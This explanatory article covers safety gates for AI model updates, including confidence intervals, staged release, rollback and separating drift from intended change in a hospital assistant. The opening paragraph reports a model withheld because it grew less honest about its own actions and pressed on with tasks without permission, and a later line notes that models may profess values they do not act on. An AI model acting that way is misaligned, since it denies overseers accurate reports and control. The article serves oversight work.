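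CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) explains that the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission. It had reportedly also become less lazy, so a single overall score might have hidden the decline.

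A gate should require evidence that an update is safe enough. If it only checks for a statistically significant decline, almost any update will pass when the test is small. Suppose both versions refuse 98% of 440 requests. With independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±1.9 points, so the true refusal rate could have fallen by that much. If the hospital will accept a fall of at most one point, it needs a larger test before it releases the update.

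Developers can still release an update in stages after it passes testing. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict the physical effects of actions, recommends testing each update on a frozen set of scenarios, releasing it gradually and keeping a version to return to. The new version can first run alongside the old one without full authority. But the survey found little direct evidence that developers can fully automate recertifying a system after each update.

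Undoing an update is also harder when a system has many parts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging several small additions to a model can undermine the conditions under which each one passed its tests. Removing one later may likewise leave an untested combination, so restoring a complete earlier version is safer.

Strict gates delay useful updates as well as harmful ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the strictness to the risk, with tighter rules for systems that can take consequential actions than for assistants that can only read. By that standard, an assistant that looks up visiting hours could update quickly, while one that recommends doses should wait for a fuller test.

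### Telling drift from a justified change

No drift statistic can show whether a change is right. The hospital wants the new guideline to change some answers, so before training, staff can write down which answers should change and which should not. They can then check the new answers against that list instead of judging them by how reasonable they sound.

| Case | Old assistant | New assistant | Judgement |
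|---|---|---|---|
| New dose, supervised patient | Declines | Recommends it | Intended |
| New dose, patient at home | Warns against it | Gives it without a warning | Drift |
| High dose of another drug | Declines | Recommends it | Drift, unless new evidence supports it |
| Painful procedure on patients who seem unconscious | Recommends it | Objects to it | Staff must decide |

In the last case, learning that these patients may feel pain seems to have changed how an old value applies. Staff can check this by varying the facts. If the assistant drops its objection when the patients have had an anaesthetic, the new fact probably caused the objection. If it now objects to painless procedures as well, something else has changed.

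Asking the assistant why it objects is less reliable, since models can say they hold the desired values and then behave differently. If staff approve the objection, they should add it to the fixed set of tests, so that losing it in a later update counts as drift.
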